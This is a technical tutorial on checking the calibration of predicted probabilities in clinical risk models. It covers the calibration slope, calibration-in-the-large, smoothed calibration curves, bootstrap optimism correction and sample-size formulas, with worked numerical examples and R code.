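# Calibration slope and smoothed calibration curves: checking predicted probabilities for overfitting and underfitting

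## What calibration is and what the two checks look for

Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. A weather model is well calibrated if rain falls on about 30% of the days to which it gave a 30% chance of rain. Most of the methods for checking this come from medical statistics, because doctors give a drug or an operation to patients whose predicted risk is above some level. The same methods work for any model that outputs probabilities.

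The calibration slope is a single number that shows whether the predictions as a whole are too extreme (too close to 0 and 1) or too moderate (too close to the average). The smoothed calibration curve is a line on a graph that estimates, for each predicted probability, how often the event occurs. The slope needs less data, but the curve can reveal errors that leave the slope unchanged.

### Probabilities, odds and logits

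A predicted probability is a model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely an event is for one case, such as one patient. The odds are the probability p that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1−p), so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Predicted probability | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.20 |
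| 0.3 | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 9.00 | 2.20 |

Logits are convenient for regression because they can take any value, while probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. A logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and treats the total, called the linear predictor, as a logit. A decision tree doesn't compute a linear predictor, but the probability it outputs can still be converted to a logit. CalibrationCurves, a package for the statistics language R, does this conversion for any probabilities the user supplies.

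Logits also give "too extreme" an exact meaning. Halving a logit moves the prediction towards 0.5. For example, the logit of 0.9 is 2.20, and half of that, 1.10, is the logit of 0.75. Doubling a logit moves the prediction away from 0.5, for example from 0.7 to about 0.84. If events to which a model gives 90% happen 75% of the time, and events to which it gives 10% happen 25% of the time, its logits are twice as large as they should be. Its calibration slope is 0.5, because multiplying the logits by 0.5 would correct them. The slope is the coefficient on the logit of the predicted probability in a logistic regression of the observed outcome on that logit, and its target value is 1.

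### Ranking cases well is a different skill

A model can rank cases correctly and still give them the wrong probabilities. The ability to rank cases is called discrimination. It is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and an AUC of 1 means perfect ranking.

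The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, so changes that preserve the order do not affect it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, its AUC was 0.91. If all of its probabilities were divided by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, but no woman would have a probability above 1%. A surgeon who followed the common advice to do more extensive surgery at probabilities of 10% or higher would then never do it.

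Poor calibration can change how many patients a model classes as high risk. Collins and Altman (2012), in *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom*, tested two models of cardiovascular risk on the general practice records of two million patients. One was QRISK2, which was built on British patients. The other was an equation from the American Framingham study, adapted by NICE, the British body that issues guidance on treatment. At the time, a ten-year risk of 20% or more counted as high. Among men aged 35 to 74, QRISK2 classed 110 in every 1,000 as high risk, and the Framingham equation classed 206. The Framingham equation overestimated men's risk by about five percentage points at nearly every age.

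QRISK2 was better calibrated than Framingham, and in Collins and Altman's tables it also had the higher AUC for both men (0.771 against 0.750) and women (0.802 against 0.776). *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites the two models to argue that a well-calibrated model can be more useful than a rival with a higher AUC, but it compares QRISK2's AUC for men (0.771) with Framingham's for women (0.776). The ADNEX arithmetic is enough to support the general argument, but these two models are not an example of it.

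The same tables allow a rough separation of the two faults. With its cut-off lowered to 15%, QRISK2 flags 191 men per 1,000, and 27 of them had a cardiovascular event during follow-up. The Framingham equation at 20% also flags 27 men who had an event, but flags 206 in total. When both use the 20% cut-off, Framingham flags 96 more men per 1,000 than QRISK2. About 81 of them are flagged because Framingham's probabilities are too high, which a different cut-off would correct. The other 15 or so reflect poorer ranking, which no adjustment that keeps the men in the same order can improve.

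### Overfitting, underfitting and new cases

A model learns from a set of past cases, called its development data, which contains both real patterns and chance ones. A model that is very flexible relative to the number of cases fits both, which is called overfitting. The chance patterns do not recur in new cases, so the model's predictions for them are too extreme. The event happens less often than predicted among cases with high predicted probabilities, and more often than predicted among cases with low ones.

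Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) produced the effect in a simulation in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*. They created a population in which four predictors had true weights of 0.21, 0.37, 0.64 and 0.77, and fitted a logistic regression to 100 patients. The estimated weights were −0.12, 0.74, 0.23 and 0.59, so the first had the wrong sign and the second was double its true value. On 10,000 new patients, this model had a calibration slope of 0.80. When they fitted the same regression to 10,000 patients, every weight was within about 0.05 of its true value and the slope on new patients was 1.00. The regression had exactly the right form both times, so even a simple model of the right form can overfit when it is fitted to too few patients.

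Underfitting, the reverse of overfitting, happens when a model is too simple, or when its builders, trying to prevent overfitting, constrain it too much. The model then misses real patterns, and its predictions are too close to the average, which makes them too high for low-risk cases and too low for high-risk ones. The guide to CalibrationCurves describes underfitting as less common than overfitting.

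An overfitted model can look excellent on its development data because that data contains the chance patterns the model learned. A reliable check therefore needs validation data, meaning cases not used to fit the model. These may come from the same population, for example when researchers hold back some of their patients, or from another hospital, region or period. A new setting is a harder test because the event may be more or less common there.

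### Four levels of calibration

In the same 2016 paper, Van Calster and colleagues sorted the meanings of "well calibrated" into four levels (mean, weak, moderate and strong), each of which includes the requirements of the levels before it.

Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted probability equal the overall event rate. Of the 894 women in the ADNEX test, 49% had a malignant tumour, so a model that gave every woman a probability of 0.49 would have perfect mean calibration but would be useless for telling the women apart. ADNEX's own probabilities added up to about 350 cancers, while 434 women had cancer. One measure of this error is calibration-in-the-large, which has a target of 0. It is negative when predictions are too high on average and positive when they are too low. ADNEX's value was 0.81.

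Weak calibration also requires the predictions to have the right spread, so calibration-in-the-large must be 0 and the calibration slope must be 1. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.05), so the spread of its predictions was about right, but their general level was not, which the slope alone would not have shown. The dementia score in *ITU-DESC* (2026) meets both conditions. When its developers tested it in UK Biobank, a large British health study, it had a calibration-in-the-large of +0.001 and a slope of 1.02.

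This level is called weak because it uses only two numbers to summarize calibration across the whole range from 0 to 1. In another of the 2016 simulations, the outcome depended on the logarithm of a biomarker, but the researchers fitted a logistic regression that used the biomarker without the logarithm. Weak calibration was perfect on the 10,000 patients in the development data, as it always is when an ordinary logistic regression is checked on the data used to fit it, whatever the model leaves out, but the predictions were still wrong in parts of the range.

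Moderate calibration, which is what most people mean by calibration, requires that among cases with the same predicted probability, the event occurs at that rate. For example, one in four patients given a predicted probability of 25% should have the disease. Two numbers cannot establish this, because a model may predict too high at some probabilities and too low at others, so the check is a curve. We can observe only whether the event happened, not its probability, and few patients share exactly the same prediction. A smoothing method therefore estimates the event rate at each predicted probability from cases with similar predictions. If the predictions are right, the curve lies on the diagonal of the plot, where the observed rate equals the predicted one. Machine learning researchers call this plot a reliability diagram.

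Only a simulation allows a direct comparison of predicted and true probabilities, because a study of real patients has only outcomes of 0 and 1. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) uses simulated patients to test AI models for data in tables, and computes the calibration slope against each patient's true risk.

Strong calibration requires the predicted probability to equal the true rate for every combination of input values. Suppose a model that uses age as an input predicts a 25% risk of disease for a group of patients. Half are under fifty and have a true rate of 15%, and half are over fifty and have a true rate of 35%. The overall rate is 25%, so moderate calibration holds, but the prediction is wrong for both age groups and strong calibration fails.

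In practice, hardly anyone can test for strong calibration. The four predictors in the 2016 simulation had three possible values each, giving 81 combinations. With 100 patients for validation, many combinations contained a single patient, and the observed rate for one patient can only be 0 or 1. Even with 10,000 patients for development and 10,000 for validation, the combinations did not lie on the diagonal. They did so only with ten million patients for each. A continuous predictor such as blood pressure makes testing harder, because there may be as many combinations as patients. The researchers concluded that strong calibration is utopian.

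### Which check tests which level

The calibration slope, together with calibration-in-the-large, tests weak calibration. The smoothed calibration curve tests moderate calibration. Neither of them tests strong calibration.

It is reasonable to stop at the moderate level. The 2016 paper includes a proof that a moderately calibrated model does no worse on average than treating everybody or treating nobody, when decisions are scored by weighing the benefit of treating people who have the event against the harm of treating people who do not. Weak calibration does not guarantee this, and a weakly calibrated model can do harm.

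The curve tests a stricter level of calibration, but the slope is still useful, mostly because it needs a smaller sample. In small samples, a smoothed curve can stray far from the diagonal even when the model is exactly right. Van Calster and colleagues recommend at least 200 cases with the event and 200 without it before drawing a curve, compared with 100 of each for the slope and calibration-in-the-large. The slope is also easier to interpret. A slope of 0.8 on new patients from the same population suggests overfitting, while a crooked curve may not indicate any specific problem.

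### Outcomes with more than two grades

Many outcomes come in ordered grades instead of a yes or no. Edlinger, Van Smeden and colleagues (2021), in *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes*, work with coronary artery disease, which doctors sort into five grades: no disease, non-obstructive stenosis (a narrowing that does not block the artery), one-vessel disease, two-vessel disease and three-vessel disease. Researchers often merge such grades into a yes or no. Edlinger and colleagues advise against this because it discards information and can lump together patients who need different treatment. An ordinal model predicts a probability for each grade, which also gives the probability that a patient falls at or above each of the four thresholds between neighbouring grades. If a model gives a patient probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 for the five grades, the probability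 of any disease is 0.70, of at least one-vessel disease 0.45, of at least two-vessel disease 0.25, and of three-vessel disease 0.10. Each of these four probabilities answers a yes-or-no question, so the slope and the curve both apply to it.

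## Fit the logistic recalibration model

The calibration slope goes back to David Cox's 1958 *Biometrika* paper "Two further applications of a model for binary regression". One of the applications was a check on probabilities, which Harrell and Lee, in *Using logistic model calibration to assess the quality of probability predictions*, describe as a way of relating "subjective probabilities" to "objective probabilities". The probabilities can come from any source, and a logistic regression fitted to the outcomes estimates what those probabilities should have been.

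Cox described the coefficient in that regression in terms of "spread". When it is above 1, the probabilities "do not vary enough", and when it is below 1, they "vary too much". Stevens and Poppe (2020) found, in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, that Cox's paper did not use the term "calibration".

The later name, "calibration slope", is odd because chemists and engineers already used it for something else. Their calibration slopes convert an instrument's reading into a quantity, so they have units and no ideal value. One blood glucose sensor, for example, has a calibration slope of 8.7 nanoamps per millimole per litre. A risk model's slope has no units and should be 1. Stevens and Poppe could not establish where the medical name came from, but suggest that it grew out of recalibration, which means adjusting an old model to new patients. Harrell and Lee's June 1987 paper fits that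 suggestion, because they turned Cox's regression into a "logistic calibration model" and used "calibrate" to mean changing a prediction. Machine learning researchers also use the regression. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists it as "Cox intercept and slope", which is close to the "Cox slope" that Stevens and Poppe would like medicine to adopt.

### The two regressions

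The method needs only the predicted probabilities and the outcomes of the validation cases, so it works even on a model whose formula is secret.

1. For each case, record the predicted probability p and the outcome Y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.
2. Convert each p to its logit.
3. Fit a logistic regression of Y on the logit: logit P(Y=1) = a + b·logit(p). The estimate of b is the calibration slope.
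4. Fit the regression again with b held at 1: logit P(Y=1) = a + logit(p). The estimate of a is calibration-in-the-large.

In R, with the logits in a variable L, the two fits are `glm(Y ~ L, family = binomial)` and `glm(Y ~ offset(L), family = binomial)`. An offset is a term whose coefficient R fixes at 1 instead of estimating.

A prediction of exactly 0 or 1 has an infinite logit, so the recalibration model can't be fitted with it. Decision trees produce such predictions whenever all the development cases in a leaf had the same outcome. Analysts usually move these predictions slightly inwards, but the slope can depend on how far they move them. The logit of 0.001 is −6.9 and that of 0.00001 is −11.5, so trying more than one value can show whether the choice matters.

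The equation is easier to picture in odds. Taking exponentials of both sides gives

odds of the event = e^a × (predicted odds)^b.

The intercept multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, and the slope raises the odds to a power. When b = 1, only the multiplication is left. Harrell and Lee point out that this is the simplest form of Bayes' rule, the correction a doctor would make on learning that a disease is more or less common in a new clinic. They also explain that the regression uses logits because a straight line through the probabilities, a + b·p, can go below 0 or above 1.

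### A slope below 1 and a slope above 1

Suppose the fit gives a = 0 and b = 0.6. A prediction of 0.9 has odds of 9, so the recalibrated odds are 9 to the power 0.6, or 3.74, which is a probability of 0.79. The right-hand column of the table shows the same calculation for a slope of 1.5, where odds of 9 become odds of 27.

| Predicted probability | Event rate if b = 0.6 | Event rate if b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
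| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

Among patients with a predicted probability of 0.1, the event is about twice as common as predicted if the slope is 0.6, and less than half as common as predicted if it is 1.5.

The gap between prediction and event rate narrows again towards the ends of the scale, although the ratio between them keeps growing. With a slope of 0.6, patients with a predicted risk of 1% have the event about 6% of the time. That error of five percentage points looks smaller on a graph than the error at a predicted risk of 10%, but if treatment starts at a risk of 5%, these patients should be treated and the model would miss them.

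### Why the two intercepts differ

Both regressions produce an intercept, and the two intercepts can differ widely. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 5% and another 1,000 a risk of 20%, and 80 of the first group and 170 of the second have the event. The model predicted 50 + 200 = 250 events and 80 + 170 = 250 occurred, so its predictions are right on average and calibration-in-the-large is 0. But the predictions are too extreme, and the regression that estimates both the intercept and the slope gives a slope of b = 0.55 and an intercept of −0.82.

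The joint intercept of −0.82 is the fitted log-odds of the event for a patient with a predicted probability of 0.5 (a logit of 0). It implies that such a patient would have the event about 31% of the time, but no patient had a predicted probability near 0.5. When a disease is rare, the joint intercept is an extrapolation far outside the data, and any slope other than 1 will push it away from 0. Mistaking it for calibration-in-the-large would lead readers to conclude that the model badly overestimates risk.

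The intercept to report is therefore the one estimated with the slope fixed at 1, alongside the slope from the joint fit. The joint intercept is still needed to correct the predictions, because the correction uses a and b from the same regression. In this example, the corrected and original predictions are equal at a probability of about 0.14, close to the average risk of 0.125.

Different programs may report different intercepts. RDocumentation's *pmcalibration*, the manual of another R package, has an example with 1,000 simulated cases in which calibration-in-the-large is −0.11. The function val.prob in the older package rms gives −0.076 for the same data because it reports the joint intercept. The difference is small here only because the slope, 1.06, is close to 1. Readers should check which regression a published "intercept" came from.

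The slope should not be reported alone either, because adding a constant to every logit leaves it unchanged. Stevens and Poppe demonstrate this with PROOF-BP, an equation that predicts the difference between clinic and home blood pressure. The outcome is a number, so the recalibration model is a linear regression, and its slope was 1.015 in one validation data set. When they added 30 mm Hg to the equation's constant, it overestimated the difference in every patient, but the slope was still 1.015. The slope was the only measure of calibration in 17 of the 33 validation papers they reviewed from 2016 and 2017.

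### The score equations

Software finds a and b by maximum likelihood, which means that it picks the values under which the observed outcomes are most probable. Write L for a case's logit and q for its recalibrated probability, so that logit(q) = a + bL. The logarithm of the probability of all the outcomes together, called the log-likelihood, is

Σ [Y·log q + (1 − Y)·log(1 − q)] = Σ [Y·(a + bL) + log(1 − q)],

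where Σ means adding over all cases. The two sides are equal because log q − log(1 − q) is the logit of q. At the maximum, the derivatives with respect to a and b are both zero. The derivative of log(1 − q) is −q with respect to a and −qL with respect to b, which leaves two conditions, the score equations:

Σ (Y − q) = 0

Σ L·(Y − q) = 0

A case's residual is Y − q. The residuals must sum to zero, both before and after each is multiplied by its case's logit.

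Suppose there are 1,000 cases at each of the five predictions in the table above, with the event rates for b = 0.6. Before recalibration, the model predicts 2,500 events and 2,500 happen, so the residuals add up to zero. But there are 111 more events than predicted at 0.1 and 76 more at 0.3, then 76 fewer at 0.7 and 111 fewer at 0.9. When each residual is multiplied by its logit, the sum is about −617. It is negative because the surplus events are among cases with negative logits and the missing events are among cases with positive ones. To bring the sum to zero, b has to be lowered from 1.

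Now suppose that the model under test is itself a maximum-likelihood logistic regression, and that the test uses its own development data. The fit that produced the model already solved a score equation for the constant and one for each input x:

Σ (Y − p) = 0 and Σ x·(Y − p) = 0 for every x.

Multiplying each of these equations by the matching weight in the model and adding them gives Σ L·(Y − p) = 0, because the constant plus the weighted inputs is the linear predictor L. This equation and Σ (Y − p) = 0 are the recalibration score equations with q = p, which holds when a = 0 and b = 1. The log-likelihood has a single peak as long as the model makes at least two different predictions, so no other values of a and b satisfy both equations. The slope is therefore exactly 1 and both intercepts are exactly 0.

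This argument holds even when the model is wrong, which is why a simulated model from Van Calster and colleagues that left out a logarithm still had perfect weak calibration on its development data. A slope of 1 on the development data follows from the algebra, so it is not evidence about the model. On new cases the weights no longer solve the equations, and overfitting usually brings the slope below 1.

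Other ways of fitting a model don't guarantee a slope of 1 on the development data. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights to prevent overfitting, replaces the zero on the right of each input's equation with a positive multiple of that input's weight. Multiplying each equation by its weight and adding them gives a positive total, so a ridge model has a slope above 1 on its development data. Stevens and Poppe note that neural networks have no such guarantee either, and recommend that developers demonstrate good calibration on development data instead of assuming it. Edlinger and colleagues note that for ordinal models, checking one threshold at a time will not give slopes of exactly 1 even on the development data, but a recalibration regression with the same form as the ordinal model will.

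### Confidence intervals

The slope is an estimate from a finite number of cases, so it needs an interval. Its standard error is approximately

1 / √[Σ W·(L − L̄)²], with W = q(1 − q),

where L̄ is the average logit, weighted by W. A slope is more precise when there are more cases and when their logits are more spread out. For the b = 0.6 example with 500 cases instead of 5,000, the standard error is 0.072 and the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.74. With 100 cases it runs from 0.29 to 0.91.

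Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, use this formula to plan studies without needing patient data. The standard error of the slope falls as the AUC rises, because a model that separates patients well gives them widely spread logits. Getting the standard error below 0.15 takes between 40 and 280 events, depending on the AUC and how common the event is. Even then, the interval extends about 0.3 on either side of the estimate, which is too wide to tell a slope of 0.8 from a slope of 1. Intervals were also wide in simulations reported in *External validation of clinical prediction models*. For a well-calibrated model of deep vein thrombosis, the interval for the slope had an average width of 0.46 in studies with about 100 events and 0.33 in studies with about 200.

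An interval can also exclude 1 by chance. In the demonstration that comes with CalibrationCurves, a logistic regression with four predictors, fitted to 1,000 simulated cases, has a slope of 0.82 (interval 0.67 to 0.98) and a calibration-in-the-large of 0.22 (0.003 to 0.44) on 500 new cases. These estimates indicate predictions that are too extreme and a little too low, but most of the slope's shortfall from 1 is probably chance, because the same simulated process produced both sets of cases and four weights estimated from 1,000 cases should overfit very little.

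The usual confidence interval for the slope treats the model as fixed, so it covers only chance variation in the validation sample. Some of the chance variation in the slope may also come from the development data. To include it, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, propose drawing many versions of the model that the development data could equally well have produced, computing the slope of each on the validation data, and adding the variance between versions to the usual variance. In their case study, uncertainty about the model made up 78% of the total variance for the slope, which makes an interval covering both sources about twice as wide as the usual one. For the Brier score (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome), the share was 12%.

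A hospital that wants to know whether a particular formula works on its patients can treat the formula as fixed and use the usual interval. The wider interval is for someone asking how reliable the evidence behind the formula is, such as a team deciding whether to collect more development data or a larger validation sample.

### The two-degree-of-freedom test

A likelihood ratio test checks both conditions of weak calibration, a = 0 and b = 1, at once. The statistic is twice the difference between the log-likelihood at the fitted a and b and the log-likelihood of the original predictions. If the predictions are weakly calibrated, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, one each for a and b, and exceeds 5.99 about 5% of the time. For the CalibrationCurves demonstration, it is 8.43 (p = 0.015).

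Harrell and Lee preferred this approach to the older method, which groups cases by predicted probability and compares observed with expected events in each group, because the older test needs a much larger discrepancy to detect miscalibration. With ten groups of new cases, they count nine degrees of freedom, which gives a critical value of 16.9. The result also depends on how the analyst groups the cases.

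The statistic splits into two parts, each with one degree of freedom. One tests calibration-in-the-large, and the other tests the slope after allowing for any error in the average. In the pmcalibration example the parts are 1.91 and 0.65, which add up to the joint statistic of 2.57 apart from rounding. None of the three is significant. Harrell and Lee used the split on two models that predict whether patients with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma will have a complete response to treatment. Each was developed on 110 patients and tested on 116 others. The model built by stepwise selection from 25 candidate predictors failed both tests. The other, built after condensing the 25 variables into one, needed a moderate correction to its average and none to its slope.

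Cox's own version of the test needs no fitting. It computes the two sums from the score equations with the original predictions in place of q, and compares them with how much they would vary by chance. For the 5,000 cases with b = 0.6, the sums are 0 and −617, and the statistic is about 325. The same event rates in 100 cases would give 6.5, just above the critical value. The predictions are equally wrong in both samples, so the p-value mostly reflects the number of cases, and the slope with its interval is more useful to report.

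### Outcomes other than yes or no

The same regression works for other kinds of outcome if a suitable scale replaces the logit. *Towards reliable predictive analytics* (De Cock Campo, 2023) gives the general form for the family of distributions that includes counts. For counts the scale is the logarithm, so the regression relates the log of the average observed count to a + b times the log of the predicted count. De Cock Campo tested this by fitting three models to 5,000 simulated cases and checking them on 1,000 others. The slope was about 1 for the correctly specified model, below 1 for an overcomplicated model that also left out two real predictors, and above 1 for a model that used only one of five predictors. Even the true expected counts gave a slope that was only approximately 1, because the validation sample was finite.

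Models with several unordered outcome categories have a slope for each comparison between categories. In the worked example of *How to develop, externally validate, and update multinomial prediction models* (2023), one comparison had a slope of 1.01 on the development data, after a correction for testing on the cases used to fit the model, and 0.78 on external data.

Survival models predict the time until an event. The most common kind, Cox's proportional hazards model, estimates each patient's risk relative to an unspecified baseline. Its recalibration has a slope but no intercept, because the baseline would absorb any intercept. CalibrationCurves therefore checks the average prediction with the ratio of observed to expected events. *Tutorial on survival modeling with applications to omics data* (2023) gives an alternative for a fixed time such as five years, which is to regress observed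 survival on predicted survival after transforming both to log(−log(survival)). When patients can have one of several competing events, *Assessing the Calibration of Subdistribution Hazard Models in Discrete Time* (2020) uses Cox's logistic regression, with one weighted row of data for each patient in each time period.

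## Choose the data on which to compute the slope

An ordinary logistic regression always has a slope of exactly 1 on its development data, so that slope can't reveal overfitting. The developers can instead resample the development data to imitate new cases, or hold some cases back and test the model on those. They or others can also test it on cases from another hospital, country or period. Resampling and held-out cases show how overfitted the model is for the population it came from, but checking whether its predictions remain reliable in a new setting requires cases from that setting.

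### Resampling the development data

A bootstrap sample is drawn at random, with replacement, from the development data and has as many patients as the original data. Some patients appear in it several times, and about 37% do not appear. A model fitted to a bootstrap sample also fits that sample's chance patterns, so it usually performs worse on the full development data than on the bootstrap sample. This drop approximates the drop in the real model's performance on new patients. Statisticians call it optimism and correct for it as follows.

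1. Fit the model to the development data and compute its slope there, which is called the apparent slope.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample and repeat every step of the model building on it.
3. Compute the slope of this new model on the bootstrap sample and again on the original data. The difference is one estimate of the optimism.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times and average the estimates.
5. Subtract the average optimism from the apparent slope.

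The table shows the arithmetic for a logistic regression with only five bootstrap samples.

| Bootstrap sample | Slope on the bootstrap sample | Slope on the original data | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Average | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The apparent slope is 1.00, so the corrected slope is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. If the joint intercept is close to 0, events that this model predicts with 90% probability happen about 86% of the time, and events that it predicts with 10% probability happen about 14% of the time.

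In *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models*, Takano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) prove that with unpenalised logistic regression the corrected slope always equals the bootstrap models' average slope on the original data, because the slope is 1 in every bootstrap sample and in the development data. With ridge regression, the two can differ. If a ridge model's apparent slope is 1.10, and its bootstrap versions average 1.12 on their own samples and 0.95 on the original data, the corrected slope is 1.10 − (1.12 − 0.95) = 0.93.

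Step 2 has to include everything the developers did with the data. If they used stepwise selection to pick six predictors out of 25, it must repeat that selection in each bootstrap sample. Refitting the model with only the six selected predictors would miss the overfitting that came from choosing them.

In R, the rms package does all this with two commands, `f <- lrm(y ~ x1 + x2 + x3, x=TRUE, y=TRUE)` and `validate(f, B=300)`. According to R Documentation's *Resampling Validation of a Logistic or Ordinal Regression Model*, adding `bw=TRUE` to `validate` repeats backward selection in each resample. The default is 40 resamples, but a comment in the examples gives 300 as normal.

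Bootstrapping cannot show how a model will perform in a different population. It also cannot reveal an error that affects the whole data set. If a clinic's blood pressure monitor read 10 mm Hg too high, its readings will be too high in every bootstrap sample too. Calibration-in-the-large is of little use at this stage, because the average prediction matches the event rate in the development data by construction. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating on the slope.

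The corrected slope can be too close to 1 for a model flexible enough to memorise individual cases. Each bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original cases, so the model is tested mostly on cases it was trained on. The .632 and .632+ variants of the method give extra weight to the cases that each bootstrap sample left out. Clinical researchers rarely use them, according to *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods* (2020).

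### How uncertain the corrected slope is

A corrected slope of 0.82 estimates the average slope of models built this way, and the model the developers publish may do better or worse. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, warn that even when the average slope is on target, the chance that any one model's slope is close to the target can be unacceptably low.

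Takano and colleagues show how much the choice of method can affect the confidence interval. They used data on 2,188 heart attack patients, 135 of whom died within 30 days, from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs. A logistic regression with 17 predictors had a corrected slope of 0.901. An older method, the two-stage bootstrap, gave an interval from 0.877 to 0.924, which would make overfitting look certain. Their own method gave an interval from 0.755 to 1.053, so the model's true slope could well be 1.

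The older method repeats the whole correction inside each bootstrap sample and reports how much the corrected slope varies. Because each corrected slope is 1 minus an average, it varies far less than the slope of one fitted model. In simulations with 40 events per predictor, the older method's 95% intervals contained the model's true slope only 15% to 20% of the time.

Takano and colleagues' method needs 100 bootstrap samples from each of 1,000 bootstrap samples. For an unpenalised logistic regression, their shortcut amounts to taking the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the slopes on the original data from step 3. On the GUSTO-I data, this gave an interval of 0.763 to 1.053, nearly the same as the full method. The shortcut's intervals are somewhat too narrow when there are few events per predictor, by about 10% at ten events per predictor in their baseline simulation.

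### A single split and cross-validation

The simplest alternative is to fit the model to, say, 700 of 1,000 patients and compute the slope on the other 300. But that model is usually more overfitted than one built on all 1,000, and the slope's standard error is about 1.8 times what 1,000 patients would give. In *Internal validation of predictive models*, Steyerberg, Harrell and colleagues (2001) compared methods on logistic regressions and found that split-sample estimates were too pessimistic and varied widely, while bootstrap estimates were stable and had little bias. *Getting Started with Bootstrap Model Validation*, a guide from the University of Virginia Library, adds that a lucky split can produce an unusually good model.

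Cross-validation wastes less data. In ten-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into ten parts, fits the model to nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. Steyerberg and colleagues found that this method had low bias and low variability but did not suit every performance measure. The slope is hard to estimate within each part because there may be few events. With 1,000 patients and a 10% event rate, each part has about ten, and a slope estimated from ten events is close to useless. The analyst can instead pool the 1,000 out-of-sample predictions and fit the recalibration model once, but the result still depends on how the patients were divided. Harrell (2017), in *Split-Sample Model Validation*, estimates that ten-fold cross-validation needs about 100 repeats to be as good as the bootstrap, which means fitting the model 1,000 times.

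A held-out sample is better when the data are plentiful or the model takes too long to refit hundreds of times. It also tests one fixed model, so it can show that this model happened to be worse calibrated than the same modelling procedure usually produces, which the bootstrap can't. But the held-out patients came from the same clinics in the same years as the patients used to fit the model, so a good slope on them doesn't show that the slope would be good at other clinics or in other years.

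### Cases from a new setting

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) uses the ISARIC 4C deterioration model as an example. The model predicts whether an adult in hospital with covid-19 will need breathing support or critical care, or will die. Its developers fitted it to 66,705 patients in 260 British hospitals and tested it on 8,239 others from London. In the test, the slope was 0.96 (95% interval 0.91 to 1.01) and calibration-in-the-large was 0 (−0.05 to 0.05). Riley and colleagues still want a further test, because vaccines and other measures arrived later and may have changed the model's calibration.

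A result from a new setting is specific to that place and time, and the slope alone doesn't show why a model is miscalibrated. A slope of 0.8 could mean that the model is overfitted or that its predictors work differently in the new setting. A bootstrap slope from the development data helps to separate these explanations. If that slope was 0.98, overfitting is unlikely to explain much of the shortfall from 1.

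Calibration-in-the-large becomes informative again, because nothing forces the average prediction to match the event rate in a new place.

### The standard error for 1,000 cases

A researcher can also use the formula for the slope's standard error, 1 / √[Σ W·(L − L̄)²], before collecting any outcomes, by assuming that the predictions are right. Each case's weight W is then p(1 − p), where p is its predicted probability.

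Suppose a model for a fairly rare event gives 1,000 patients four different risks.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Expected events | Patients × p(1 − p) | Logit | Logit minus weighted mean | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 400 | 8 | 7.84 | −3.89 | −1.77 | 24.5 |
| 0.05 | 300 | 15 | 14.25 | −2.94 | −0.82 | 9.6 |
| 0.10 | 200 | 20 | 18.00 | −2.20 | −0.07 | 0.1 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 30 | 21.00 | −0.85 | 1.28 | 34.3 |
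| Total | 1,000 | 73 | 61.09 | | | 68.4 |

The weighted mean logit is −2.12, and the standard error is 1/√68.4 = 0.12. If the estimated slope were 0.82, its 95% interval would run from about 0.58 to 1.06, so 1,000 patients would not be enough to establish that the model is overfitted.

Half the information comes from the 100 patients at the highest risk. The 200 patients with a predicted risk of 10% contribute almost nothing, because their logit is so close to the weighted mean that a change in the slope hardly alters their predictions. If the 1,000 patients were spread evenly over predictions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the sum would be 234 and the standard error 0.065.

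When nobody knows the distribution of the predictions in advance, the 2021 paper by Pavlou and colleagues gives an approximation that needs only the event rate r, the AUC and the number of cases n:

standard error ≈ √{[1 / (2r(1 − r)z²) + 2] / n},

where z is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability equal to the AUC (0.58 for an AUC of 0.72). For an event rate of 10% and a standard error of 0.15, they calculate that a study needs 2,020 patients if the AUC is 0.64, 860 if it is 0.72 and 510 if it is 0.80. Those figures come from a more exact calculation. The short formula can ask for up to 20% too few events at AUCs up to 0.8, and it does worse above that.

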